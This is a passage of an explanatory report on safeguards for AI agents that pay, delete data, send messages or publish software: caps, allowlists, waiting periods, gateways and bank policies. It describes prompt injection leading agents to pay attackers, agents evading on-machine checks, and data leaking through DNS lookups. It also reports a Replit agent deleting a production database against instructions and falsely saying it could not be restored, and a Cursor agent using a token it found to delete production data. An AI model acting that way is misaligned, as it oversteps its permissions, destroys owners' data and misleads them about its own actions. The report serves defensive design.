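| Location | Possibly a data centre far from the owner | The same place |
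| Payee | Often a new seller | A new account that looks like a seller |
| Amount | Varies with the task | Any amount the attacker chooses within the usual range |
| Time | Any hour | Any hour |

Software designed around human behaviour will probably flag many honest agents. Suppose agents make 2% of the million transfers in the earlier example, and the score wrongly flags half of their honest payments. That adds about 10,000 false alarms, almost doubling the total, and only one challenge in about 826 is for a fraudulent transfer. If the bank then adjusts its software to ignore remote servers and odd hours, it will also miss thieves who show the same signs.

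When a thief uses stolen credentials, the bank normally has a chance to notice the unfamiliar device. It loses that chance with a prompt injection, because the payment comes from the owner's own agent. The attacker may also have the agent read the account's history and choose an amount and time that fit it.

Mills (2026) writes in *Scoop* that many American banks can't determine whether an agent's activity follows the customer's instructions. One executive said that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to tell an authorised agent from one that had got in on its own. Some agents had also contacted call centres, where staff might expect to speak to the customer.

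Most of Mills's sources are anonymous, and the claim that agents acted independently should be treated with caution. A bank that can't see the owner's instructions can't easily know that an agent ignored them. Morgan Stanley told Mills that it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

A separate login for each agent would make scoring easier because the bank could compare an agent's payments with that agent's own record instead of its owner's habits. If an agent has paid the same twelve suppliers every month for a year, a payment to a thirteenth stands out at any hour. Software may be more predictable than people at routine jobs, although a shopping agent that looks for the cheapest seller will still make many unexpected payments.

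### Banks that block agents

Several banks have responded by blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not allow "just any outside agent" in. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks agents it detects using customers' credentials, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which connect outside apps to bank accounts.

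Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) announced a similar block on 27 October, citing fraud and harm to consumers, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). The block covers online banking and other RBC services that require a login. 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026) describes an internal memo that also mentions legal liability and the risk that agents will do things customers don't expect.

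BMO, another large Canadian bank, confirmed the next day that it doesn't let agents use its digital services or carry out transactions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). TD Bank made its own announcement on 4 November (Forster, *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking*, 2026). MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) lists CIBC among the banks that block agents.

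Blocking agent payments is simpler than scoring them, because the bank doesn't have to decide which ones are fraudulent. But it still has to recognise the agent, and an agent that uses the owner's browser and password may look much like the owner. A block will therefore work best against agents that identify themselves, which are probably not the most dangerous ones.

Customers who want to use an agent may also switch to other payment methods, including crypto wallets, where stolen money is harder to recover. None of the banks has published fraud figures from before and after its block, so it's too early to say whether the blocks reduce losses.

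### Letting agents look but not pay

Mills reports that most American banks allow, or plan to allow, a compromise in which an agent can read account information but can't move money. They already give budgeting apps this kind of access. Muse can read balances and transactions this way through Plaid, a company that connects apps to financial accounts.

The brokerage Charles Schwab similarly blocks agents that try to log in to clients' accounts, according to Cohen's *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (2026). But 金融界's *划清界限* (2026) reports that outside models can look up balances and research through a dedicated server. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks agents because nobody knows who is responsible when an outside agent causes a loss.

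Read-only access prevents a compromised agent from sending money through that connection, but it doesn't keep the account information private. An attacker who learns that an owner has €80,000 in savings and pays a certain builder every month can write a much more convincing fake invoice.

Since August, Scalable Capital, a German bank, has let customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to set up savings plans and place trades, as long as the customer approves each trade. The assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. That blocks the most direct theft, but a compromised assistant could still recommend a bad trade, and the customer might approve it.

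### Card networks and the Federal Reserve

Card networks have more reason than banks to make agents' purchases work, since they earn money when people pay by card. In September, Visa and Mastercard released products for managing the risks of AI agents, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026). The two networks are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing another protocol, Poppy, through which an agent identifies itself to a business and gets the customer's permission.

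Such protocols could help banks and merchants tell a customer's agent from a thief's. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. A thief's agent that shops with those cards may behave just like a customer's agent, but it should have difficulty proving that the cardholder authorised it.

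Proof of identity doesn't show that an agent is following its owner's wishes. An agent that follows a planted instruction still has valid credentials, so it will identify itself correctly while it pays the attacker. A bank that lowers the risk score of every identified agent would make this attack easier.

Waller discussed these problems on 29 September at Sibos, a banking conference in Miami. He said people need to trust the arrangements for authentication, liability and fraud before more autonomous payments can become widespread, according to webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026). PYMNTS's *Fed's Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (2026) describes the change as a layer on top of proving that the person trying to pay is authorized to do so.

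Waller also suggested that purchases between businesses may suit agents because they tend to follow explicit rules, according to PYMNTS's *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (2026). These purchases are a promising place to start. If a company has approved an order for 40 chairs at €60 each, its software can check that the agent is paying €2,400 to the supplier's listed account. It doesn't need to infer from the time of day or the agent's location whether the payment is fraudulent. When a household asks its agent to "find something nice for dinner", the software has much less to check.

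## Where the rules are enforced and who may loosen them

Limits, allowlists, holds and authentication steps work only if the agent can't change them or the software that enforces them. In practice, a daily cap of $2,000 doesn't restrict an agent that can raise it to $50,000. Similarly, checking a payment against the order for 40 chairs works only if the agent can't edit the order or the software that compares the two.

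### Four places to enforce a rule

An owner can put a rule in the agent's instructions, in separate software on the agent's machine, with a custodian or gateway, or in a smart contract. A custodian, such as a bank or an exchange, holds the money. A gateway is a service that runs on another computer, holds the keys, and checks each request before making the payment.

| Where the rule is | How an attacker who controls the agent could get past it | Whom the owner has to trust |
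|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | By having the agent ignore them | The model, and everyone whose text it reads |
| Software on the agent's machine | By changing its files or using the keys directly, unless something keeps the agent out | The software's maker and whoever set up the machine |
| A custodian or gateway | Through any settings the agent's login can change | The company's staff and systems |
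| A smart contract | Through a flaw in the code, or a permission the contract gives the agent | The programmers, and anyone who can change the contract |

An instruction such as "never send more than $500" may prevent some ordinary mistakes, but it can't cap the loss from a compromised agent, which may follow the attacker's instructions instead.

Software on the same machine can enforce a rule if the agent can't reach it. In the browser version of AESP, Wang puts the signing keys, the owner's policies and the running totals in a separate process. The agent can only send requests to that process, which reads the amount and recipient from the transaction itself, so the agent can't misstate them. The process also saves its records where the agent can't write, such as a file that belongs to a different user account. Wang concedes that the guarantee doesn't hold if the agent can call the signing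 functions directly. An agent that can run any command under the owner's own login could probably do that, or edit the records.

The owner must also trust the company that updates the software. In December 2025 an attack on one version of the Trust Wallet browser extension cost users about $7 million. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said an insider was probably involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *Binance’s CZ Says Trust Wallet Will Refund $7M After Security Hack* (2025).

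For most owners, a custodian is the best choice to enforce the rules, since breaking into the agent doesn't give an attacker access to the custodian's computers. But the custodian can't tell the agent from the owner if both use the same login. Kraken's *What is the Global Settings Lock (GSL)?* warns that someone who gets into an unlocked account can turn off the second factor for trading and then trade. The agent therefore needs its own login or API key, without permission to change settings.

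### Tightening at once, loosening slowly

A rule that is too loose can cost the owner the whole balance, while one that is too tight delays some payments. Owners should therefore be able to tighten rules immediately, but loosening them should require both a wait and proof that the owner wants the change.

Several exchanges already make customers wait to turn off a protection. Coinbase International Exchange turns on an allowlist immediately but takes 24 hours to turn it off. Kraken has a broader lock on account settings, and the customer chooses in advance how long unlocking will take.

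| Service | Protection | Wait to turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase International Exchange | Allowlist | 24 hours |
| Coinbase Exchange | Allowlist | 48 hours |
| Gemini | Waiting period for new addresses | 7 days |
| Kraken | Lock on account settings | 24 hours to 30 days |

The Coinbase figures date from 2024 and may have changed. The allowlist needs to stay in force throughout the wait, as it did under the old Coinbase Pro rules described in *How does whitelisting in the address book work?* Gemini customers in the UK and the European Economic Area can also cancel the change before it takes effect.

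The wait before a rule is loosened has to be longer than the owner takes to notice an attack. Suppose an attacker takes over an agent at 8 p.m. on Friday and immediately asks to turn off the allowlist, and the owner next looks at the account at 8 a.m. on Monday. With a 48-hour wait, the allowlist turns off on Sunday evening, 12 hours before the owner looks. With a seven-day wait, the owner has until the following Friday evening to cancel the request.

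The same reasoning applies to caps. If D is the wait before a higher cap takes effect, the earlier bound of min(B, L × ⌈T/W⌉) holds only if the detection time T is no longer than D. If T is longer, only the balance limits the loss. With $50,000 in the account, a cap of $2,000 per 24 hours and a detection time of 60 hours, a 72-hour wait limits the loss to $6,000. With a 48-hour wait, the attacker can take all $50,000.

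An attacker will use whichever change takes effect first, so a seven-day wait for new addresses gives little protection if the whole allowlist can be turned off in a day. Coinbase Exchange lets customers edit a saved address, and an exchange that allows this has to treat the edited address as a new one. Deletions can safely take effect immediately, as they do on Coinbase Exchange.

Some account changes loosen a rule without appearing to. A new email address can divert the alerts the owner relies on, so Binance.US blocks withdrawals for 120 hours after a customer changes theirs. While Kraken's lock is on, nobody can change the email address, add a withdrawal address, or add or change a second factor or an API key. An owner should check beforehand whether they can still delete the agent's key while the lock is on.

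### Binance's Withdraw Protection

In May 2026 Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, introduced a lock that blocks all of a customer's on-chain withdrawals for one to seven days. According to its announcement, in Ada Derana's *Binance Introduces “Withdraw Protection,” a New User-Controlled Security Feature for Asset Protection* (2026), customers can end the lock early only if they chose that option beforehand, and only with both an authenticator app and a security key. By default, the lock lasts two days and can't be ended early, according to *CRYPTO THEFT*, a post by the user DivineBNB on Binance's site.

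Binance says it can't override the chosen period either. Traders Union's *Binance unveils Withdraw Protection, enabling time-locked withdrawal blocks in coercion scenarios* mentions an exception for law enforcement orders. If that is right, Binance can lift a lock, and customers depend on its internal rules about who may do so.

The feature is for people whom a robber might force to hand over their cryptocurrency, but the strict version would also stop a compromised agent or a deceived owner from withdrawing funds. Trading stays open, so a compromised agent could still swap the owner's savings for a worthless token. The lock also blocks the agent's legitimate withdrawals, so it suits savings better than the account an agent pays from. The owner has to remember to restart the lock when it ends.

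### When several policies apply

An owner can loosen a rule by accident in AESP, where the most permissive policy that matches a payment decides.

Suppose policy A allows payments of up to $2,000 to the landlord, and policy B allows up to $50 to anyone. The owner also added policy C months ago to pay for an urgent boiler repair, then forgot about it. Policy C allows up to $5,000 to anyone.

| Payment | A or B must allow it | A and B must both allow it | A, B or C must allow it |
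|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 to the landlord | Paid | Not paid | Paid |
| $40 to a new shop | Paid | Not paid | Paid |
| $4,000 to a thief | Not paid | Not paid | Paid |

Keeping separate permissions and adding one overall cap on all payments is better than requiring every policy to permit each payment, which would block the rent as well as the theft. An overall cap of $2,000 a day would block the $4,000 payment even though the forgotten policy permits it. An expiry date on policy C would have removed that policy altogether.

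Wang relies on the owner not to issue overly broad policies, and requires the owner to authorise changes that widen what an agent may do. Raising a limit, broadening the agent's role or clearing the allowlist requires a fingerprint or face scan. Clearing the allowlist needs a scan because an empty allowlist permits payments to anyone, so deleting the last address removes the restriction instead of tightening it.

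Five other changes require only a confirmation on the review screen:

- adding an address
- removing the permitted hours
- lowering the minimum balance
- turning off the review of the first payment
- extending a policy's expiry date

Adding an address deserves stricter treatment, because a thief needs only one address. Wang also sets no waiting period for any of the eight changes, so an owner who is tricked into approving a change has no time to reconsider. Adding a second policy isn't one of the eight, but the software accepts a policy only if the owner has signed for it.

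Wang's software also requires the owner's signature to freeze an agent. That is stricter than necessary, since freezing only tightens the limits on the agent. A monitoring program or a family member could be allowed to freeze the agent but not to unfreeze it, at the risk of an occasional needless interruption.

### What ERC-8196 requires

Ethereum's developers publish standards so that wallets and other software can work together. Cronian and Johnson (2026), in *ERC-8196*, specify a smart-contract wallet that carries out an agent's action only if it complies with a policy the owner has set. The standard has final status. Besides identifying the agent and the owner, each policy must contain:

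- the permitted actions, such as "transfer" or "swap"
- lists of permitted and blocked contracts
- a maximum value per transaction
- the times at which the policy starts and expires
- the highest risk score the agent may have

Before every action, the wallet looks up the agent's current risk score under a companion standard, ERC-8126, and refuses if the score is above a set maximum. The field for this maximum is confusingly named `minVerificationScore`. Lower scores mean less risk, so an owner who enters 80 thinking it is strict would admit far riskier agents than one who enters 20. The wallet must also keep a log in which each entry includes a digest of the previous one, so that anyone can detect tampering.

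The standard leaves important protections to whoever builds the wallet. A daily cap is optional, so a wallet can meet the standard without limiting the total loss. Both caps are in wei, the smallest unit of ether, but a USDC transfer normally moves no ether. A wallet that checks only the ether value would allow a USDC transfer of any size. The list of permitted contracts doesn't by itself restrict who receives USDC, because the transfer goes to the token's own contract and the recipient's address is inside the data. The wallet has to read that data to limit the amount of USDC sent or who can receive it.

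The risk score helps against agents with a bad record, such as links to sanctioned funds. It is unlikely to help against prompt injection, because an honest agent's score does not change when it reads a planted instruction.

Cronian and Johnson set no minimum wait before a looser policy takes effect. A wallet could use the required start time to add one. It would accept a stricter policy immediately but refuse a looser one unless its start time was at least, say, 72 hours away.

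### Lost devices, support desks and insiders

A service needs a way to let owners back in when they lose their phones or forget their passwords, but an attacker may try to use it too.

Kraken offers a Master Key, a separate credential that removes the settings lock immediately. According to Kraken's *What is a Master Key?*, the credential also blocks an unwanted password reset, even if an attacker controls the customer's email. It can be a physical security key, which Kraken recommends, or a fixed password. An agent might find a password saved on its computer, but it can't use a security key that is locked away.

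Someone who loses the Master Key has to wait three days by default to unlock the account settings, according to Kraken's *I can't unlock my account settings*, and support staff can't shorten the wait. Nobody can add a new Master Key while the lock is on, so the owner has to create one before turning it on. Kraken's *Setting up the Global Settings Lock (GSL)* points out that the wait, which gives an owner time to stop an attacker, also applies to the owner.

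Gemini requires institutional customers outside Europe to contact support to turn off the waiting period for new addresses. In the UK and the European Economic Area, the same applies to custody accounts and accounts with several users. Support staff can help a customer with a genuine problem, but an attacker can deceive or bribe them. A compromised agent could make deception easier if it has access to the owner's email, identity documents and payment history. Before connecting an agent, an owner should ask what proof the support desk would accept, and whether the agent could supply it.

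The theft of $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, more than four times the size of the Bybit theft, shows how much damage criminals can do by deceiving a custodian's staff. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that attackers approached a software engineer with a fake job offer and had the engineer download an assignment containing malicious code at the second interview. They later took control of two more devices, reached the company's wallet tools and made the first transfers through Binance's own signing service. The FBI and other American agencies blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied involvement.

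The attackers deceived engineers rather than support staff, but a similar trick could work on anyone who can change a customer's settings. Customers' own allowlists and locks couldn't have helped, because the thieves didn't withdraw the money through customers' accounts. Binance also said it lost valuable time because it had to work out how to revoke access during the attack. Before an agent handles real money, its owner can avoid a small version of this problem by practising how to cut it off.

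A service can make its support desk safer by requiring two employees to approve each override and by notifying the customer at their old phone number and email address. It can also hold withdrawals after any recovery, as Binance.US does after a change of email address. Some banks avoid remote overrides by requiring customers to appear in person. Customers of OCBC who lock a fixed-term deposit have to unlock it at a cash machine, which a software agent can't do. But when the deposit matures and the bank pays it into an ordinary account, the money is unlocked unless the customer locks it again.

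### When the owner is locked out

A long wait is worth more on a large balance than on a small one. In the earlier example, a 72-hour wait reduces the possible loss on a $50,000 balance by $44,000. If the chance of such a theft is 1% a year, the wait is worth about $440 a year, which justifies perhaps $200 a year in late fees and missed purchases. On a $10,000 balance, the wait reduces the possible loss by only $4,000 and is worth about $40 a year, so the owner would do better with a shorter wait or a smaller balance.

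Many urgent payments don't require a looser rule. If a boiler breaks and the repair costs $3,000, the owner can approve that one payment on a separate device and leave the agent's $2,000 cap in place. Raising the cap for the repair would leave the agent with the higher allowance until someone remembered to lower it. One-off approvals need their own weekly limit, since a scammer could ask for several.

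A Master Key or similar override lets the owner act quickly, and a compromised agent can't use it if the owner keeps it out of the agent's reach. It doesn't protect an owner who is tricked into using it, for example by a scammer who says the account is in danger. An owner who worries more about scams than delays could give the key to a relative or colleague.

Emergency locks can also do harm. Authentication emails from Deribit, a cryptocurrency derivatives exchange, include a link that locks the account immediately, with an option to disable its API keys. Unlocking can take several business days, according to Deribit's *Emergency locking an account*, and the customer can't trade in the meantime. Someone who has borrowed to trade could lose heavily if the market falls during the lock. An agent that can read the owner's email could open the link by mistake.

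An owner who adds their own offline wallet to the allowlist in advance can move money there immediately if an exchange seems unsafe, while an attacker gains nothing by sending it to the same place. This doesn't work during a strict Binance lock, which blocks withdrawals to every address, or if the exchange itself stops withdrawals. Law360's *Binance Suspends Withdrawals After $6.3B Crypto Heist* reported that Binance did so after the October theft, and *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (Cabral, 2026) reported that it lifted the freeze about four weeks later. An owner who relies on an agent to pay bills from an exchange account should keep at least a month's expenses somewhere else.

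## The same controls for deletions, messages and software releases

An agent without access to its owner's money can still delete a database, email a customer list to a stranger or release a harmful program. Limits, allowlists, holds and step-up authentication can restrict these actions too, but the best control depends on what the owner can still do after the action.

| Action | What the owner can do afterwards | Controls that fit best |
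|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | Restore it, if a copy survives | A hold before permanent deletion, and backups the agent can't delete |
| Destroying an encryption key | Usually nothing, so the data stays unreadable | A hold during which the key doesn't work |
| Releasing a software package | Withdraw it, but not from people who have installed it | Extra authentication for the publisher, and a waiting period for users |
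| Sending a message or publishing a secret | Apologise, or change the secret if it is a password | An allowlist of recipients, or a hold before sending |

Holds suit deletions especially well because delaying them does little harm. A cloud provider that holds a deletion for 48 hours usually only has to store the data for two more days, whereas someone may be waiting for the money when a bank holds a payment for that long.

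### Deletions that the owner can cancel

Companies often encrypt their stored data, so deleting one key can make a whole archive permanently unreadable. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, therefore makes customers of its key management service schedule a deletion 7 to 30 days ahead, with 30 as the default. The customer can cancel before the wait ends. For keys in AWS's payment cryptography service, the range is 3 to 180 days and the default is 7.

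The key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion. A program that still needs the key will probably fail during the wait, and the owner can set an alarm for any attempt to use it. A held payment gives no such warning, since nothing goes wrong until the money leaves. Even with a key, the mistake may go unnoticed for 30 days if the program runs only once a quarter. Some keys also have a public half that people can download and keep using to encrypt data during the wait. They get no warning that nobody will be able to decrypt the result.

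A compromised agent could still cause an outage by scheduling a deletion, and it might choose the shortest wait. An AWS policy setting lets the owner restrict which waiting periods the agent may request. Letting the agent disable keys but not schedule their deletion is safer still, because the owner can re-enable a key at any time.

For ordinary files and databases, the usual hold is a soft delete, which hides the data but keeps it for a set period. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted projects for 30 days, but users can empty it immediately. An agent with permission to both delete projects and empty the trash can bypass the hold.

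Permanent deletion should require extra authentication. Amazon's S3 storage service has a setting for this, called MFA Delete. In a storage area that keeps old versions of files, an ordinary deletion only hides the file. With MFA Delete on, permanently removing a version requires a code from a separate device. As with payments, this works only if the agent can't get the code.

S3 can also lock a backup until a fixed date. In the strictest mode, even the account's administrator can't delete the backup or shorten the lock. This protects the backup from an agent with stolen administrator access, but it also prevents the owner from erasing personal data early. The owner can still lose any work done since the last backup, which could be up to a day's work with nightly backups or three months' work with quarterly ones.

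### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports his claim that the agent deleted the production database, the one in live use, although he had told it not to change any code without permission.

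The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback anyway and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. An owner should therefore check with the storage service, not the agent, before giving up on deleted data or building something new on top of it.

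The rollback limited the damage, but an allowlist of databases would have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones, according to Fortune (2025). An agent without access to the production database can't delete it, even if it ignores an instruction to leave it alone.

A similar case in April 2026 did more harm. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes what happened at his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate environment for testing. It ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. In an unrelated file it found an API token that Crane had created to manage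 web domains but that also allowed deletions. The agent used it to delete the production volume with a single command, in nine seconds.

The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest one PocketOS could use was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

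Railway recovered the data about three days after the deletion, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane wrote his account before the recovery and believed the deletion had destroyed the backups along with the volume. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters.

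Even a one-hour hold would have changed the outcome, because Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions by software took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48 hours to deletions by software.

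A narrower token might also have helped. Railway offered tokens limited to one project or one environment, though Abdelwahab concedes that the company didn't make the choice obvious. But none of the types he lists is limited to one kind of action, so a token created to manage the live site's domains could perhaps still have been used to delete the site's data.

Owners should test the undo function before they need it. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer who had accidentally deleted a development volume describes reattaching it within the grace period. The volume's status was "Ready", but it was still scheduled for deletion and the customer couldn't open the files.

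### Grading actions by severity and environment

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) proposes rules for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. The rules depend on what the agent is trying to do and where.

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
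| Propose, such as drafting a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the change before it takes effect |
| Act, such as restarting a program | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice | Needs approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting a program | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

When an action needs approval, a gateway suspends it and shows a person the exact command, the reason for it and a preview of the result. The approval covers only that command and expires, like an approval tied to one payment. Where possible, Narasimha gives the agent a way to propose a change instead of making it, so a person can review the change and reverse it later.

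A command has to be graded by its settings as well as its name. An agent may have good reason to change how many copies of a program are running, but setting the number to zero shuts the program down. Narasimha blocks that setting at the gateway and again inside Kubernetes, so the second check still works if an attacker steals a token and bypasses the gateway. The sample rule for the second check covers programs but not the storage volumes that hold their data, so an owner who copied it would need a separate rule to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

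The software also has to look up the environment itself instead of relying on the agent to identify it. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the mistake is easy to make. Under Narasimha's rules, a deletion in staging would have needed approval too, and someone at PocketOS might have noticed which volume the command named. The agent also couldn't have used the token it found, because the network rules would have blocked a direct connection to Railway.

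Narasimha reports no measurements, so nobody yet knows how often the scheme would stop a harmful action or delay a useful one. The scheme also suits messages less well than deletions, because an email to a real customer does the same harm whether the agent sends it from a development or production environment.

### Waiting periods for new software versions

Most programs rely on packages, which are code that other people publish in public registries such as npm. An attacker who steals a maintainer's login can release a malicious version of a popular package, and automatic update tools may install it within hours. In March 2026 attackers did this to axios, a widely used JavaScript package. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) notes that npm allows packages to be withdrawn within 72 hours of release. Withdrawal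 stops new installations but doesn't remove the package from computers that already have it.

Users can protect themselves from malicious code in a new release with a cooldown, a waiting period during which their update tool ignores the new version. Other users and automated scanners may find the code in that time, so the user doesn't have to do anything, whereas a hold on a payment requires the owner to notice the problem.

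The evidence for short waits is fairly good. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and involved 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. Of those 40, the longest-lasting stayed online for two and a half days, so a three-day wait would have worked as well as a seven-day one.

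The sample includes only attacks that somebody discovered and wrote about, so it probably favours those found quickly. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux computers, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024, so a seven-day wait wouldn't have stopped it.

Few projects used a waiting period when they had to turn it on themselves. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool, had adopted one by the end of April 2026, or about 9%. Seven days was the most common choice. Since July, Dependabot has waited three days by default, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Security updates are exempt because delaying a fix leaves a known weakness open.

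A waiting period can fail without the user noticing:

- The installer pnpm waits one day by default, but Santos-Grueiro found that it installs a newer version anyway if no older one fits. Setting the wait explicitly makes it strict.
- An old version of pnpm ignored the setting altogether, as Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, notes from a report on one attack. Recent versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error if they don't recognise a setting.
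- An attacker might add a malicious file to a release that is already old enough to pass. PyPI, the main registry for Python, now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. That still leaves a gap for a tool that waits three days and counts from the release date instead of the file's own date.

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait depend on others to install the bad version first. The objection is fair if attacks are discovered only when they harm someone, because discovery would then take longer as more people waited, and the 3.1-hour median would no longer be a good guide. Scanners weaken the objection because they can examine a package without anyone using it. Critics quoted by Socket, a security company, argue that attackers can outwait the delay, but the attackers' code would then have to get past the scanners for several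 days.

GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes staged publishing, in which software uploads the finished package to a queue and a maintainer has to approve it with a second factor before anyone can install it. A project can let its automated systems submit packages to the queue but not publish them directly. This suits an agent that prepares releases, as long as the maintainer checks each package rather than approving it out of habit.

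### Stopping a message before it leaves

Once an email reaches someone outside the company, the sender can't reliably get it back. Delayed sending holds the message in an outbox for a set time so the sender can cancel it. Gmail allows at most 30 seconds, which is enough for someone who spots a mistake just after pressing "send", but not for an owner who is in a meeting while their agent writes emails.

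In the earlier example of holds, even an hour was too short for most owners to notice a problem. For sensitive messages, the agent should save a draft and let the owner send it, so that nothing is sent if the owner doesn't respond.

An allowlist of domains, the parts of email addresses after the @ sign, needs less attention. A company's mail server could let the agent write to colleagues and twelve suppliers, and reject messages to any other domain, including lookalikes. But if the list includes gmail.com, the agent can write to anyone with a Gmail account. A rule that lets the agent reply to anyone who has written to it is just as weak, because an attacker can email the agent first.

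An agent that is blocked from sending email may still be able to send the same information through a web page, so Narasimha's design also has an allowlist of internet hosts, limited mainly to the gateway and the service that runs the language model. The sample rule still lets the agent look up any website's address, and an attacker can hide small amounts of data in those lookups. The model's provider also receives whatever the agent reads.

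### Why a cap works badly for secrets

A spending cap limits harm because financial losses add up. Two losses of $1,000 cost the same as one loss of $2,000. Information has no comparable unit. Sending the same password ten times may do no more harm than sending it once, and a single short sentence can reveal a planned merger.

If an agent may send 1 megabyte a day outside the company and the owner takes 60 hours to stop it, the formula for payments gives a maximum of 3 megabytes. At 100 bytes per customer, that is enough for the names and addresses of 30,000 people. The password to the whole customer database might take up only 20 bytes, so even a cap of a few hundred bytes a day wouldn't stop the agent from sending it.

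The owner can still reduce what the agent can read, which plays the same role as the balance in the payment formula. In Narasimha's design, separate software holds the passwords and uses them on the agent's behalf, so the agent has none to reveal. Passwords that expire after an hour also limit the damage, because a thief has only that long to use them, but a medical record can't be made to expire.

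A limit on the number of items works better when the items are similar. An agent that answers customers' questions might need to open 40 records a day. If it can open at most 60 in any 24 hours, an attacker who controls it for 60 hours could see at most 180. But one of those records might contain only a delivery address, and another a diagnosis.

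## Whether the fraud evidence carries over to AI agents

Almost all the evidence on limits, allowlists, holds and step-up authentication comes from fraud against people. An owner who expects the same protection against an agent's failures relies on five premises:

1. The controls reduce fraud against people.
2. Agents fail in ways that resemble this fraud.
3. The agent can't pass the checks itself or change the rules.
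4. Someone attentive reviews the payments that the controls hold up.
5. The delays and refusals cost less than the losses they prevent.

Some controls depend on fewer assumptions than others. A daily cap limits an agent's total losses even if nobody has shown that caps reduce fraud, as long as the agent can't raise the cap and someone eventually stops the agent. A hold also requires a person to read the notice and recognise the problem.

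### Evidence that the controls work

Second factors have stopped most attempts to hijack accounts, but national fraud figures don't isolate the effect of holds, and there is little data on how many thefts allowlists have blocked at exchanges. There is arguably little evidence to carry over to AI agents.

Researchers can make up for the missing evidence on limits and allowlists by testing agents directly. Uchibeke (2026) did this in *APort Vault*, using attacks from a public contest in which people competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to talk an AI agent in a simulated bank into making forbidden payments. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of these attacks on 14 models, with and without a separate program that checked each transfer against the rules. The table covers the three sets of rules that had a list of one or three approved recipients and a cap of $500 to $2,500 per payment.

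| | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed test runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The zero isn't surprising, because the program only compares each recipient with a list, and no argument can change the result. The more useful finding is that the program still allowed 25,453 of the 25,640 transfers it checked. Of its 187 refusals, 148 were for forbidden recipients.

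Even without the check, the models paid a forbidden recipient in only 0.18% of runs. In about 80% of those failures, the attacker's messages included a forged record showing that the bank had already verified the recipient. The attacks came from 790 separate sessions, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.38% per session at the 95% confidence level.

Every request in the trial came from an attack, so the trial doesn't show how much legitimate work the rules would block. Uchibeke also didn't judge whether the payments to approved recipients were justified, and an attacker who gets an agent to pay a real supplier for nothing still causes a loss. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the program, but has published the data so others can check the counts.

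There seems to be no comparable trial of holds with agents, so the case for holds still depends on evidence from people.

### Agents that fall for scams and agents that pay twice

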